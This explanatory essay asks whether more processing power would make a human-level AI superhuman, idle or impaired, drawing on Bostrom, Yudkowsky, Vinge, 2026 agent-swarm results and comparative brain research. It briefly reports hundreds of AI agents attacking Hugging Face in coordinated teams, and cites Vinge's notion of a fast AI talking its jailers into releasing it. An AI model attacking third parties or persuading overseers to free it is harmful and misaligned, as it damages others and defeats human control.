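# Would a human-level AI benefit from more processing power, or be harmed by it?

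## What does more processing power mean for a mind?

A human-level AI does intellectual work about as well as a capable person. Suppose a company doubles the hardware such an AI runs on. Many people predict that the AI would soon far surpass humans. Others think a mind may be unable to use capacity it did not develop with, or that the extra capacity may disrupt it, as surplus connections seem to disrupt some human brains in autism and epilepsy.

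"Doubling the hardware" is too vague to settle that dispute. Processing power is the computation available to a mind, and an owner who gets more of it can use it in five ways: run the same mind faster, let it think longer about each problem, give it more units, add connections between its existing units, or run more copies of it.

The simplest effect of more processing power is faster thought. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) wrote that an AI would think twice as fast on hardware of twice the speed. After a few more doublings, it would be what he called a weak superintelligence, with about the abilities of a human brain but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of his later book, summarises three ways a mind can exceed ours. It can be faster, it can be a collective of many smaller minds, or it can be better in quality,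 meaning that it does intellectual work that people cannot do in practice at any speed. An owner can buy more speed or more minds in measured amounts, but not more quality, and according to the guide it is not obvious what multiplying quality by some factor would mean.

### Neurons, synapses and parameters

The human brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. One neuron influences another through a junction called a synapse. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron, making a pulse more likely, while others inhibit it. The neuron adds up these inputs and sends a pulse if the total is high enough. Learning consists largely of changes in the strength of synapses, and it continues while the brain works.

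Bostrom used these facts to estimate the brain's processing power. He assumed that each neuron has 5,000 synapses and that each synapse carries 100 signals a second, at 5 bits per signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec started instead from the retina, whose work programmers already knew how to reproduce on a computer, and scaled up to the whole brain, which gave him 10¹⁴. Bostrom attributed the thousandfold difference to redundancy: large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise. If that is right, counting the brain's parts is a poor way to estimate how much useful computation it does, and adding more parts of the same kind might make it more reliable without giving it any new ability.

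An artificial neural network is a much simplified relative of this arrangement. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ from other units, multiplies each by a strength w, adds a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The strengths and constants are the network's parameters, and their number is the model size. Training sets the parameters. A program feeds the network examples, measures its error, and works backwards through the layers to find which way each parameter should move to reduce that error. It then shifts them all slightly and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the finished network, normally with its parameters fixed. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude performs inference one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The network computes a next token from the text so far, adds it to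 the text, and computes again. Training compute and inference compute are the computation used in each stage.

Writers often compare a brain's synapses with a network's parameters. Simpleheart's *Why Brains Beat AI* objects that this reduces the brain to a single dimension, because dendrites, the branching fibres of a neuron, also process signals, and nothing in present AI reproduces them. The objection is fair, and it is a reason not to infer a network's limits directly from a brain's. But in both, the strengths of connections hold much of what the system has learned, so the strength of a new connection has to be set somehow.

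The networks also allow a rough budget. If a network uses every parameter for every token, inference costs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. With P parameters, n copies running and s tokens a second from each copy, the bill is

C ≈ 2 × P × s × n operations a second.

An owner who doubles an AI's processing power can double its speed, the number of copies or the size of the model, but only one of these. At double the speed, the model can give an answer of the same length in half the time, or generate twice as many tokens of reasoning in the same time. Real machines don't follow this exactly, because moving numbers in and out of memory often limits speed more than arithmetic does.

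### Speed, time and copies: the same mind, used differently

Anthropic's *Fast mode* already offers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from the same model, with "no change to intelligence or capabilities". This is expected, since the result of a calculation does not depend on how long it takes. Brain cells, however, respond to signals that arrive close together, so speeding up half of them would change which signals coincide, and so change the brain's design. A speed-up leaves a mind unchanged only if it is uniform, which is easy to achieve in a digital network.

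Longer thinking also leaves the model's design unchanged, but it changes the answer. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason for thousands of tokens before replying. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that researchers found it far more capable than its predecessors. OpenAI had changed the training as well as the thinking time, so the gain didn't come from longer thinking alone. Anthropic's effort setting, which is separate from fast mode, is a purer example because it controls how many tokens the same model uses on a response. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including its own reasoning, so sound steps and mistakes both carry forward.

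Copying has no human counterpart. A trained network is a list of numbers, and, as Bostrom pointed out, a later machine can load that list and perform at the same level without repeating the training. In 2026 Anthropic set 1,000 agents (models that work through a task with tools such as a code editor) to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. All the agents ran an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2, and one led the other 999. According to a Russian report, *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), they finished in 28.7 hours, while an earlier effort with dozens of agents had taken 11 days.

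The comparison somewhat favors the larger team, which started with 47 auxiliary results from previous work. It also produced about a third as many tokens in total as the smaller one. Adding agents divides the work but does not by itself reduce the total, so something besides the number of agents must have improved.

Running more copies of a mind does not have the same effect as running one mind faster. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a collective needs a task that can be split into parallel parts, has more communication overhead, and cannot finish any single part as fast as one quick mind could. In its example, a person running at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side would be only slightly faster than one.

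### Units and connections: a different mind

Adding units to a mind changes the system being run. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram compares a cat's 100 million or so neurons with a person's 100 billion, observes that people have language built from recombinable parts and cats apparently don't, and asks what 100 trillion neurons might make possible. The comparison is a vivid thought experiment but weak evidence, because cats and people differ in far more than neuron count. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues that physical limits would soon block both an increase in the brain's neurons and faster communication between them. A machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull, but its budget still limits its size.

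Adding units to an artificial network usually adds connections too. If each of 1,000 units in one layer feeds each of 1,000 in the next, there are a million connections. With 2,000 units in each layer, there are four million. With only twice the parameters, such layers can therefore be about 41 per cent wider.

Another option is to add connections without changing the units. The University of Cambridge's *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?* describes research by Cambridge neuroscientists on how brain circuits might use additional connections to learn faster and more precisely. They found that extra connections can help up to a point. But if every new pathway adds noise to the signal it carries, they said, the gain eventually disappears as the circuit grows (Medical Xpress, *Does a bigger brain make you smarter?*, 2019). This is a theoretical prediction about learning with unreliable synapses,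 and nobody has tested it by adding connections to a person's brain.

Differences between people are consistent with the idea that more wiring is not always better. Learning and the Brain's *The Neuroscience of Intelligence* summarises a study in which the neuroscientist Erhan Genç and colleagues associated higher intelligence with sparse, efficient circuitry and less activity in the cortex during reasoning. This correlation doesn't show what would happen to someone who gained connections.

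The formula for a single unit shows why these two options alter a mind's design. Adding an input to the unit adds a term, wx, to its sum. If w is zero, the unit behaves exactly as before. If w is a random number, the new term disturbs a sum that training had tuned without it. If further training finds a useful value for w, the unit can respond to something that did not affect it before.

### Help, idleness and harm

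Those three values of w illustrate on a small scale what can happen to the whole machine. Extra power helps if the system solves harder problems, makes fewer errors or gets the same results sooner. It goes unused if performance stays the same. It does harm if the system performs worse, becomes unstable or develops disordered thinking.

Idle capacity is easy to overlook because the work still gets done. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents working together had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, later said he had no evidence that the job required so many. According to Understanding AI, 1,000 might have done nearly as well, but OpenAI had not compared the two because running thousands of agents is so expensive. Speed can also be wasted, because an AI that does research has to wait for its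 experiments to finish, however quickly it thinks.

Whether capacity counts as idle also depends on what one measures. In Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, which the same article describes, 100 agents far outperformed 10 or 30 when all had two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had longer. The additional agents were therefore useful for meeting a deadline but added little to the final result.

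Harm here means harm to the system's own functioning, not to anyone else. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by organising themselves into teams and dividing the work. The attack was bad for Hugging Face, but it isn't an example of harm in this sense, because the group functioned rather well as a collective mind.

What happened at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, looks more like a plain loss of performance. An early swarm of its agents, trying to rebuild a database program, got bogged down in merge conflicts, which arise when several workers make clashing edits to the same code. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that every configuration of a reorganised system passed all the tests. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* similarly reports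 that Anthropic's first attempt at the theorem with several agents stalled when they lost track of the state of the project, and recovered once they had a shared record of it. In both cases the problem was how the agents were organised, and it was fixed without reducing their processing power.

Instability is a state in which small disturbances grow instead of dying away. Suppose that each firing neuron sets off 0.9 others on average. A burst of 100 firing neurons then shrinks to about 35 after ten rounds. At 1.1, the same burst grows to about 260 and keeps growing until something stops it. An epileptic seizure is a familiar example of runaway activity. Disordered thought is harder to define, but it includes reasoning that wanders off topic, contradicts itself or mistakes noise for meaning. According to the science magazine Mètode, a brain can have too many neurons as well as too few, and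 some syndromes that produce oversized brains also involve neurological deficits.

### Why the answer matters, and why tests have become possible

The three outcomes imply very different futures for an AI that has just reached human level. If added hardware helps, the AI could pull ahead of people about as fast as its owner can buy chips. If the hardware mostly sits idle, progress has to wait for better designs or better training. If it does harm, each enlargement makes the system worse until the damage is repaired. The answer may also differ among the five ways of using the added hardware. A mass of untrained connections could plausibly derange a digital mind, but it is hard to see how a uniform speed-up could.

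For a long time, people could only argue about this question. In 2013, when there was little to observe, the economist Bryan Caplan dismissed talk of superintelligence in a piece for Econlib, on the ground that observation teaches more than imagination, and said he would believe it when he saw it. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) listed three working electronic devices that its models had designed from scratch and two open problems in black hole physics that they had solved. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents under Fable 5.2 also built a prototype operating system in eight days. In remarks quoted in TheZvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called the model "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), or "jagged AGI",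 meaning that its ability is very uneven from one task to the next.

These systems are close enough to a capable person, on enough kinds of work, to serve as test subjects. A customer can change a system's speed, thinking time or number of copies and keep everything else the same. A developer can train networks of several sizes on the same data and compare them. No one can do the equivalent with people, so the evidence from brains has to come from natural differences between species or individuals, where neither size nor wiring ever varies without other things varying too.

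## Why might extra hardware make a human-level AI superhuman, and why might it not?

Most arguments about giving a human-level AI more hardware date from 1993 to 2014, when nobody had such an AI to test. The arguments about speed assume very little, but those about size assume that a larger mind would find a use for its extra parts, which is much harder to establish.

### Faster thought and the speed explosion

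A human-level AI would need only faster processors to become what Bostrom calls a weak superintelligence, a mind with human abilities and a much higher speed. In a 2005 postscript, he applied the idea to an upload, a program that reproduces a particular person's brain in detail. At first the upload would work exactly as the original brain did, only faster. Programmers might later improve its structure.

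There seems to be plenty of room for a speed-up. According to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs through about 2 billion clock cycles. That is ten million times as many, but the real gain would be far smaller because a processor needs many cycles to imitate one neuron. Because neurons are slow, the brain can fit no more than about a hundred successive steps into a second, and it relies on doing an enormous number of things at once. A machine could do that too, and could also run long chains of steps quickly.

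Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, calculated that even a 10 per cent speed advantage over an otherwise equal rival gives a mind more than a month of extra thinking time every year.

If the fast minds work on making faster computers, their lead could also feed on itself. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces this idea, the speed explosion, to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and quotes a compact version that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. Human-level AIs take two years over the first doubling. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

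2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which speed would be infinite. Physics rules that out, as Chalmers acknowledges, but he thinks the physical limits probably lie far above human speed.

The sum counts only thinking time, but Sotala names the time needed to build the computers as a likely bottleneck. Suppose that manufacturing and installing each generation of chips takes six months, however fast its designers think. The first four doublings then take 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and the interval never falls below six months. Growth is still quick, but it becomes ordinary exponential growth, with ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, taking about nine years.

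Waiting also limits what a fast mind can do with its speed. Gwern, in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, imagines sending researchers into a sealed room where a year passes for every day outside. The room would be surprisingly useless, because its occupants would age and couldn't order a missing part or ask a colleague outside whether their approach was wrong. A digital mind running 365 times faster than a person would avoid most of these problems, since it wouldn't age, could stay connected to the world, and could switch tasks while it waited. But a web page that loads in a second would feel to it like a wait of about six minutes. A pure speed-up should therefore help most with work that rarely needs an answer from outside, such as proving theorems.

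### Why a larger mind might be a better one

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. He also points out that emulating a human brain more accurately won't produce a mind more intelligent than a human's. That would require altering the emulated mind, and the simplest alteration to propose is adding more of the same parts.

A machine has room for extra hardware. According to the excerpt on AI Impacts, a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, whereas slow nerves limit the size of a brain. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second at most, so a brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres for any two parts to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second. A machine that sent its signals as light could do the same at the size of a dwarf planet. A machine could also have a larger working memory. People can keep only four or five items in mind at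 once, and a machine that held many more might immediately see relationships that people have to work out piece by piece.

None of this shows that the machine would think better with more hardware. Sotala argues that it could. The brain works in parallel, so general intelligence must depend at least partly on methods that can use many processors at once. Extra parallel power might not make such a mind faster, but the mind could pursue more trains of thought and weigh more considerations before making a decision. Sotala adds that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species, and infers that more parallel power could make a mind more intelligent in general.

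A commenter who signed as Carl, writing under Caplan's 2013 post on Econlib, argued that human intelligence varies with brain size, and that ten times as many neurons would be far outside the range of human variation. Carl concluded that pushing the features that already distinguish clever people from others would lead to a superhuman mind. The size of the increase makes the argument attractive but also weakens it, because the trend would have to hold far beyond the range in which anyone has observed it, and it might flatten or reverse.

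Extra tissue is only useful if it can take on work, and there is some evidence that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can adapt to new work. In an experiment Bostrom describes, researchers replaced the normal input to the hearing area of newborn ferrets with input from the eyes, and the area became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can also use their visual cortex to read Braille. If cortex learns from whatever input it receives, more cortex could presumably learn more. But these changes began early in life, and Bostrom says that other areas can often take over after brain damage if it happens early too. Tissue added to an adult brain might therefore be less useful than the same tissue present from childhood.

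Whales and dolphins are the obvious counterexample to the idea that larger brains produce greater intelligence. A sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's, yet whales show no sign of human-level language or abstract thought. Bostrom suggests that a simple difference in design could explain this, perhaps as slight as an inborn drive to learn about abstract relationships. If so, size can still help, but it achieves little without the right design.

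The question would at least be easy to test in software. According to the excerpt on AI Impacts, one could add neurons to a chosen area of an emulated brain's cortex, or make the existing ones more or less excitable, and see what happened. Sotala imagines a digital mind that makes thousands or even millions of copies of itself, modifies each one, tests them over a long period and deletes those that got worse. Even if most enlargements destabilised the copies, the mind could keep the few that worked. The danger is that the tests could miss some damage, and Sotala concedes that some modifications could cause problems that appear only in the long term.

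### The growth of the human brain

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks to human evolution for evidence about the effect of extra neurons. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Natural selection tends to divide energy among the organs so that a little more would add the same number of surviving descendants whichever organ received it. If extra energy brought more benefit in the immune system than in the brain, animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system would leave more descendants, and the shift would continue until the benefits were equal.

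Suppose that a mutation improves the brain's algorithms, its methods of processing information, so that it can do the same thinking with 19 per cent of the body's energy. If extra neurons add little to thinking, or if better thinking adds little to survival, the species should evolve a smaller brain and use the saved energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to a home that is already as bright as its owner likes, where more efficient bulbs only reduce the bill. But if extra neurons are valuable, the brain should grow, because better algorithms make each neuron more productive. Economists call the equivalent effect the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more on it in total.

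After the split from chimpanzees, the brains of our ancestors and their close relatives grew, and human brains are now around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky concludes that larger brains significantly improved thinking during this period, and that better thinking significantly improved survival and reproduction.

He acknowledges that this is little evidence of how large the gains would be. He thinks most of the differences between humans and chimpanzees are almost certainly algorithmic. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ancestral brain fourfold had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much faster. It is also unclear why brains stopped growing. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains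 than ours. Extra neurons may have become less worthwhile.

Differences between living people also limit how much we can expect from extra hardware alone. Yudkowsky notes that a brain 25 per cent larger than average is within the normal range, so an increase of that size can't produce superintelligence by itself. The mathematician John von Neumann, who awed other great scientists of his time, does not seem to have needed a brain even twice the normal size.

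The evolution of the human brain also differs from a hardware upgrade to an existing AI because no hominid acquired a mass of extra neurons as an adult. Each brain grew up with the neurons it had, and over about five million years natural selection eliminated enlargements that worked badly. This history is good evidence that extra capacity can help when the design has had time to adapt to it, but much weaker evidence about the effect of adding capacity to a fully developed mind.

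### What a bigger brain might grasp

If enlargement did work, the AI might have more concepts. Wolfram, who designs software for mathematics and science, notes that many processes have no general shortcut, so the only way to learn their outcome is to follow them step by step. He calls this computational irreducibility. Such processes still contain some regularities, and brains rely on finding and using them. The concept "rock", for example, captures a useful one. Human languages have perhaps 30,000 common words, and Wolfram suggests that a larger brain could handle many more, along with more deeply nested sentences and higher levels of abstraction. It might also notice analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn.

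The gains Wolfram describes are mostly a matter of degree. With the same overall architecture, a larger brain would still have a single stream of thought, and it would probably take longer over each decision because it had more to process. It could not predict everything, since no finite brain can overcome computational irreducibility. Some apparent limits of the brain are also limits of education. Over four decades, Wolfram has watched programming ideas that once seemed hard to understand become familiar to people whose brains were no bigger. His evidence is mainly an analogy with artificial networks and his own experience of designing a programming language, so his account of what extra capacity could be for is plausible, but it doesn't prove that a mind would use it.

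### Dogs, geniuses and spare hardware

Running a limited mind faster may only produce the same limited thoughts sooner. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from living a thousand years as a dog. He thinks the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the mind first. He therefore distinguishes weak superhumanity, which is only faster thinking, from strong superhumanity, which would require a different kind of mind.

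Unlike the dog, a human-level AI would have the language and mathematics that let people build on earlier results, so a thousand years of its thinking could add up in a way that a dog's could not. Vinge thought that a prisoner who could think a million times faster than his jailers would find a way to talk them into letting him out. But extra time can't make up for an ability that a mind lacks altogether, and human minds may lack some important ones.

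Vinge also briefly mentions a possible harm, without arguing for it. He says a weakly superhuman mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million times human speed, three weeks outside would be more than 57,000 years inside, and no human mind has ever run for that long. Sotala suggests saving a copy of an upload while it is rested and returning to that copy when the running version tires. The restored copy would lose whatever the tired version learned after the save, unless someone had written it down.

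Caplan is sceptical, noting on Econlib that clever adults typically don't get cleverer with age, even if they devote their careers to studying intelligence. Commenters replied that these people have no good way to alter their own brains, whereas a program may be able to rewrite its own code. The opening post of *The first AI probably won't be very smart*, a 2014 discussion on LessWrong, counters that people can already buy a readout of their own DNA, and this hasn't made anyone a genius. Others in the discussion answered that being able to change the code matters more than being able to read it, and that a programmer can test a change to software far sooner than anyone could test a change to human DNA.

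None of the clever adults in Caplan's example ever received a faster or larger brain, so their failure to improve doesn't show what extra hardware would do.

Caplan's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off, so each gain in intelligence should be smaller than the last. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent gain leads to one of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Those gains would total about 21 per cent, however many generations followed. A steady gain of 10 per cent per generation would multiply intelligence more than a hundredfold in 50 generations. The argument for an intelligence explosion depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent systems are at least proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Neither Chalmers nor Caplan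 has data to show which series is closer to the truth. One of Caplan's commenters pointed out that a process that levels off may also do so far above the human level.

More practically, there may be no spare hardware. A hardware overhang exists if the software for human-level AI arrives when computers are already much more powerful than it needs. The AI's owner could then immediately speed it up or copy it. Vinge expected something like this because he thought writing the software would take many false starts while hardware kept improving. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay from December 2018, finds this implausible because developers with a promising AI would hardly leave available computers unused for years. The system would therefore already be running near the limit of what they could provide.

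The first human-level AI might even think more slowly than a person. The LessWrong post cites a simulation of one second of brain activity that took one of the world's largest computers 40 minutes. At that rate, an AI would think 2,400 times more slowly than a person. If computing speed doubled every 18 months, as one reply assumed, the AI would need about 17 years to reach human speed.

Some ways to reduce the computation an AI needs, however, may become possible only after the AI exists. Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power was a thousandth of Bostrom's. To run a human-level AI with that little power, programmers would have to replace each group of 1,000 neurons with software that did the same job with much less computation. Bostrom thought they might need a complete working brain before they could find such replacements. In that case, an AI that at first used all of the world's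 largest computer could later run up to a thousand times faster on the same machine.

Present AI systems create another sort of overhang, because training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it. Wolfram estimates that the computation needed for training is roughly the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. Producing a token takes a roughly similar amount of computation per parameter. So the computation that trained a model on ten trillion tokens would let it write about ten trillion tokens. At ten tokens a second, a single copy would need more than 30,000 years. If the training lasted three months, the same machines could in principle run over 100,000 copies for the next three months. The practical number is lower, since chips read text in bulk more efficiently than they write it one token at a time. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI ran teams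 of 1,000 and 10,000 agents in 2026, which confirms that developers have the hardware for a great many copies.

The objection applies more strongly to larger models. A developer who has used every available chip to train one model can't train another ten times the size without more chips, more time or a more efficient method. The developer is therefore likely to have enough spare hardware from the start to run extra copies and let them think for longer, but may not have enough to train a much larger model.

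### Why evolution hasn't already done it

If a larger brain would be so useful, why don't people already have one? In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) call this kind of question the evolutionary optimality challenge and pose it to any proposed human enhancement. They agree that attempts to improve poorly understood complex systems often backfire, but they describe three circumstances in which people could hope to do better than evolution.

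One reason extra hardware might help is that the balance between the benefits and drawbacks of a bigger brain has changed. The brain makes up only 2 per cent of the body's mass, yet in newborns it accounts for 60 per cent of the energy used. For ancestors who often went hungry and had no surgeons to help with difficult births, the drawbacks of a bigger brain might have outweighed the benefits. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have reduced those drawbacks for people. An AI doesn't have to be born, and its owner can buy more electricity.

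Natural selection favours descendants, while the owner of an AI wants solutions to problems. Yudkowsky notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had only one child. NZ, a commenter on Caplan's post, argued that a longer working memory would hinder people because our short attention span suits the tasks we typically perform. Even if that is true of everyday life, it is no reason to give a machine that does mathematics a short memory.

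The last is access to tools and materials that evolution lacked. Fast electronic switches and optical cables are clear examples.

The challenge therefore has a good answer for a machine if food, childbirth or slow nerves kept human brains small, but not if the reason lies in how large networks behave. Bostrom and Sandberg make a similar distinction about sleep. If its only function were to save energy, staying awake would just require more food. But sleep has other functions, so reducing it may do damage. The same reasoning applies to synaptic pruning, the removal of synapses as a brain develops. If pruning mainly saves energy, an AI can probably do without it, but if it also keeps activity stable or removes misleading connections, an AI with surplus connections may need an equivalent.

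*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that a very capable mind would need many specialised parts, and that getting them to cooperate, without one dominating or slowing down the rest, would take a lot of trial and error. Giving one part more processing power could upset a balance that worked before. Sotala's method of testing modified copies might find a new balance, but the tests would take time and use some of the added hardware.

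### What each view predicts

The most optimistic forecasts depend on improvements to an AI leading to further improvements. Yudkowsky uses a number k for how much further improvement each one makes possible, by analogy with a nuclear reactor, where k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the gains die away in what he calls an intelligence fizzle. If it is slightly above 1, progress resembles the steady growth of the world economy. If it is well above 1, there is an explosion. He thinks extra hardware alone might raise k past 1, just as adding identical uranium bricks can make a reactor self-sustaining, but he sees no way to estimate the probability.

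*Against the singularity hypothesis* similarly takes the strong claim to be that the general intelligence of artificial agents grows at an accelerating rate, through repeated self-improvement, until it causes a break in human history. An AI could become superhuman after a single upgrade without any of that happening, so evidence against an intelligence explosion is not evidence that extra hardware is useless.

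If Sotala and Carl are right about size, larger brains should tend to go with greater ability after researchers control for other differences. Artificial networks should also keep improving as developers enlarge them, and a trained model should benefit from added capacity after further training. People who share their view would also expect longer thinking and more copies to help, at least on problems hard enough to need them.

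If Vinge's dog is a better guide, performance should level off. Bigger and faster versions of an AI would fail at much the same problems until someone improved the design or the training. The fizzle is a severe form of this, in which each equal step forward takes, for example, ten times as much computation as the last. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution counts against the most severe versions, since the step from early hominids to humans did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. But better algorithms may matter more than hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms for about 43,000. Because the two factors multiplied, the faster machines still made a large difference.

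People who expect extra power to do harm have to predict an actual decline, such as errors becoming more common as a network grows, new connections setting off activity that the system can't control, or reasoning getting worse the longer it continues. The decline also has to persist after further training and attempts to rebalance the system's parts. If a little retraining fixed it, the owner of a human-level AI would probably accept the temporary harm in order to enlarge the system.

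## Do bigger brains think better?

Animals with larger brains tend to solve problems better, and people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests. Both patterns have big exceptions. A cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow isn't any smarter, according to Scientific American.

### Brain size across species

A large body may need a large brain just to run it, because it has more skin to monitor and more muscle fibres to control. To allow for this, biologists devised the encephalization quotient, which is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body. A common formula, with both masses in grams, is

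expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3)

For a 65-kilogram person, that comes to about 195 grams. A human brain weighs about 1,400 grams, so the person's quotient is a little over 7. Bottlenose dolphins score 5.3 and oxen 0.5.

Some of the other scores are harder to believe. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, note that the African elephant scores only 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. They also note that capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly.

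In 2007, the psychologist Robert Deaner and colleagues tested whether correcting brain size for body size helps predict mental ability. They had already found that some primate species consistently beat others on a broad range of mental tasks, which let them estimate each species' general ability. They compared eight measures of brain size as predictors of that ability. According to Grand Valley State University's *Bigger Is Smarter!*, the sizes of the whole brain and of the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals, were good predictors, but the measures that corrected for body size were not.

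A later and much larger set of tests had a similar result. Experimenters hid food under one of three cups and let 421 animals from 41 primate species choose a cup immediately, after 15 seconds or after 30 seconds. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* (van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) found that brain mass predicted the share of correct choices and the encephalization quotient did not. The result was borderline across all 41 species but clear among the 11 species with at least ten animals tested. In the paper's model of those 11, each doubling of brain mass went with an increase of about 8 percentage points in the share of correct choices. If every doubling brings the same gain, each extra gram of brain adds less than the one before. Larger-brained species also did better when there was no delay, so the test probably measured attention as well as memory.

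The pattern is less clear outside primates. In 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested self-control in many mammals and birds. In one task, an animal repeatedly found food in the same cup, then watched the experimenter move it to another cup and had to resist going back to the first. In the other, it had to reach through the open end of a transparent cylinder instead of grabbing directly at the food inside. Across all species, brain size was the best predictor of success. But *Self-control has a social role in primates* argues that only monkeys and apes did better than chance in the cup task, and that brain size predicted their scores but not those of other mammals.

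*Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016) discusses an experiment in which birds with larger brains did better at a self-control task, but birds as a group did as well as primates with much larger brains. Brain size seems to matter among similarly built animals, but much less when comparing animals that are built differently.

Even among primates, larger brains serve the senses and movement as well as thinking. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, found that brain size predicted the complexity of a species' senses and movements about as well as it predicted mental performance. These abilities evolved together, so comparing species can't show what would happen if an animal gained capacity for thought alone.

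### Whales, elephants and the number of neurons

Deaner admitted that whales and elephants are a problem for his finding because they have larger brains. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel has proposed solving this by counting the neurons in the cortex instead of weighing the brain.

Her team counts them by grinding a piece of brain in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, stirring the liquid until the nuclei are evenly spread, and counting those in a few small samples under a microscope. A stain shows what fraction of the nuclei came from neurons. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues applied the method to a whale in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025).

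| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.4 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Northern minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that many of these help to control the trunk, which has no bones or joints to limit how it bends. In the cortex, the elephant has about a third as many neurons as a person. Gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion cortical neurons and chimpanzees about 8 billion. Of these animals, humans have the most, followed by the great apes, much as one would expect from their behaviour.

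Whales and elephants have so few cortical neurons for their size because those neurons are large and widely spaced. In most mammals, species with bigger brains also have bigger neurons. A rodent brain with twice the mass of another has only about 60 per cent more neurons, while a primate brain with twice the mass has roughly twice as many. According to Scientific American, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

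Other researchers have counted far more neurons in whales. An earlier study of minke whales found 12.8 billion in the neocortex, four times the new figure. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* gives an average of 37.2 billion for ten pilot whales, almost twice what the same method gives for humans. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons doesn't explain why people outthink whales either.

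Those studies counted cells in thin slices and scaled up to the whole cortex. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues object that the earlier minke study used only 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons in each brain. The objection is persuasive, partly because the two methods roughly agree about the cells that aren't neurons, which are common enough that even a small sample contains plenty. But the new whale count and the elephant count each come from half the brain of one animal, and the team has only a prediction for pilot whales, of about 3 billion neurons.

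If the lower counts are correct, they favour the idea that more of the same parts can make a better mind. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the proportions expected of a primate with that many neurons. It stands out mainly for its number of neurons. However, people have less than twice as many cortical neurons as gorillas, which seems a small difference given how much more people can do. Either a modest increase in neurons brings enormous gains, or something else changed too, such as the algorithms that Yudkowsky thinks mattered most.

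### Brain volume and IQ

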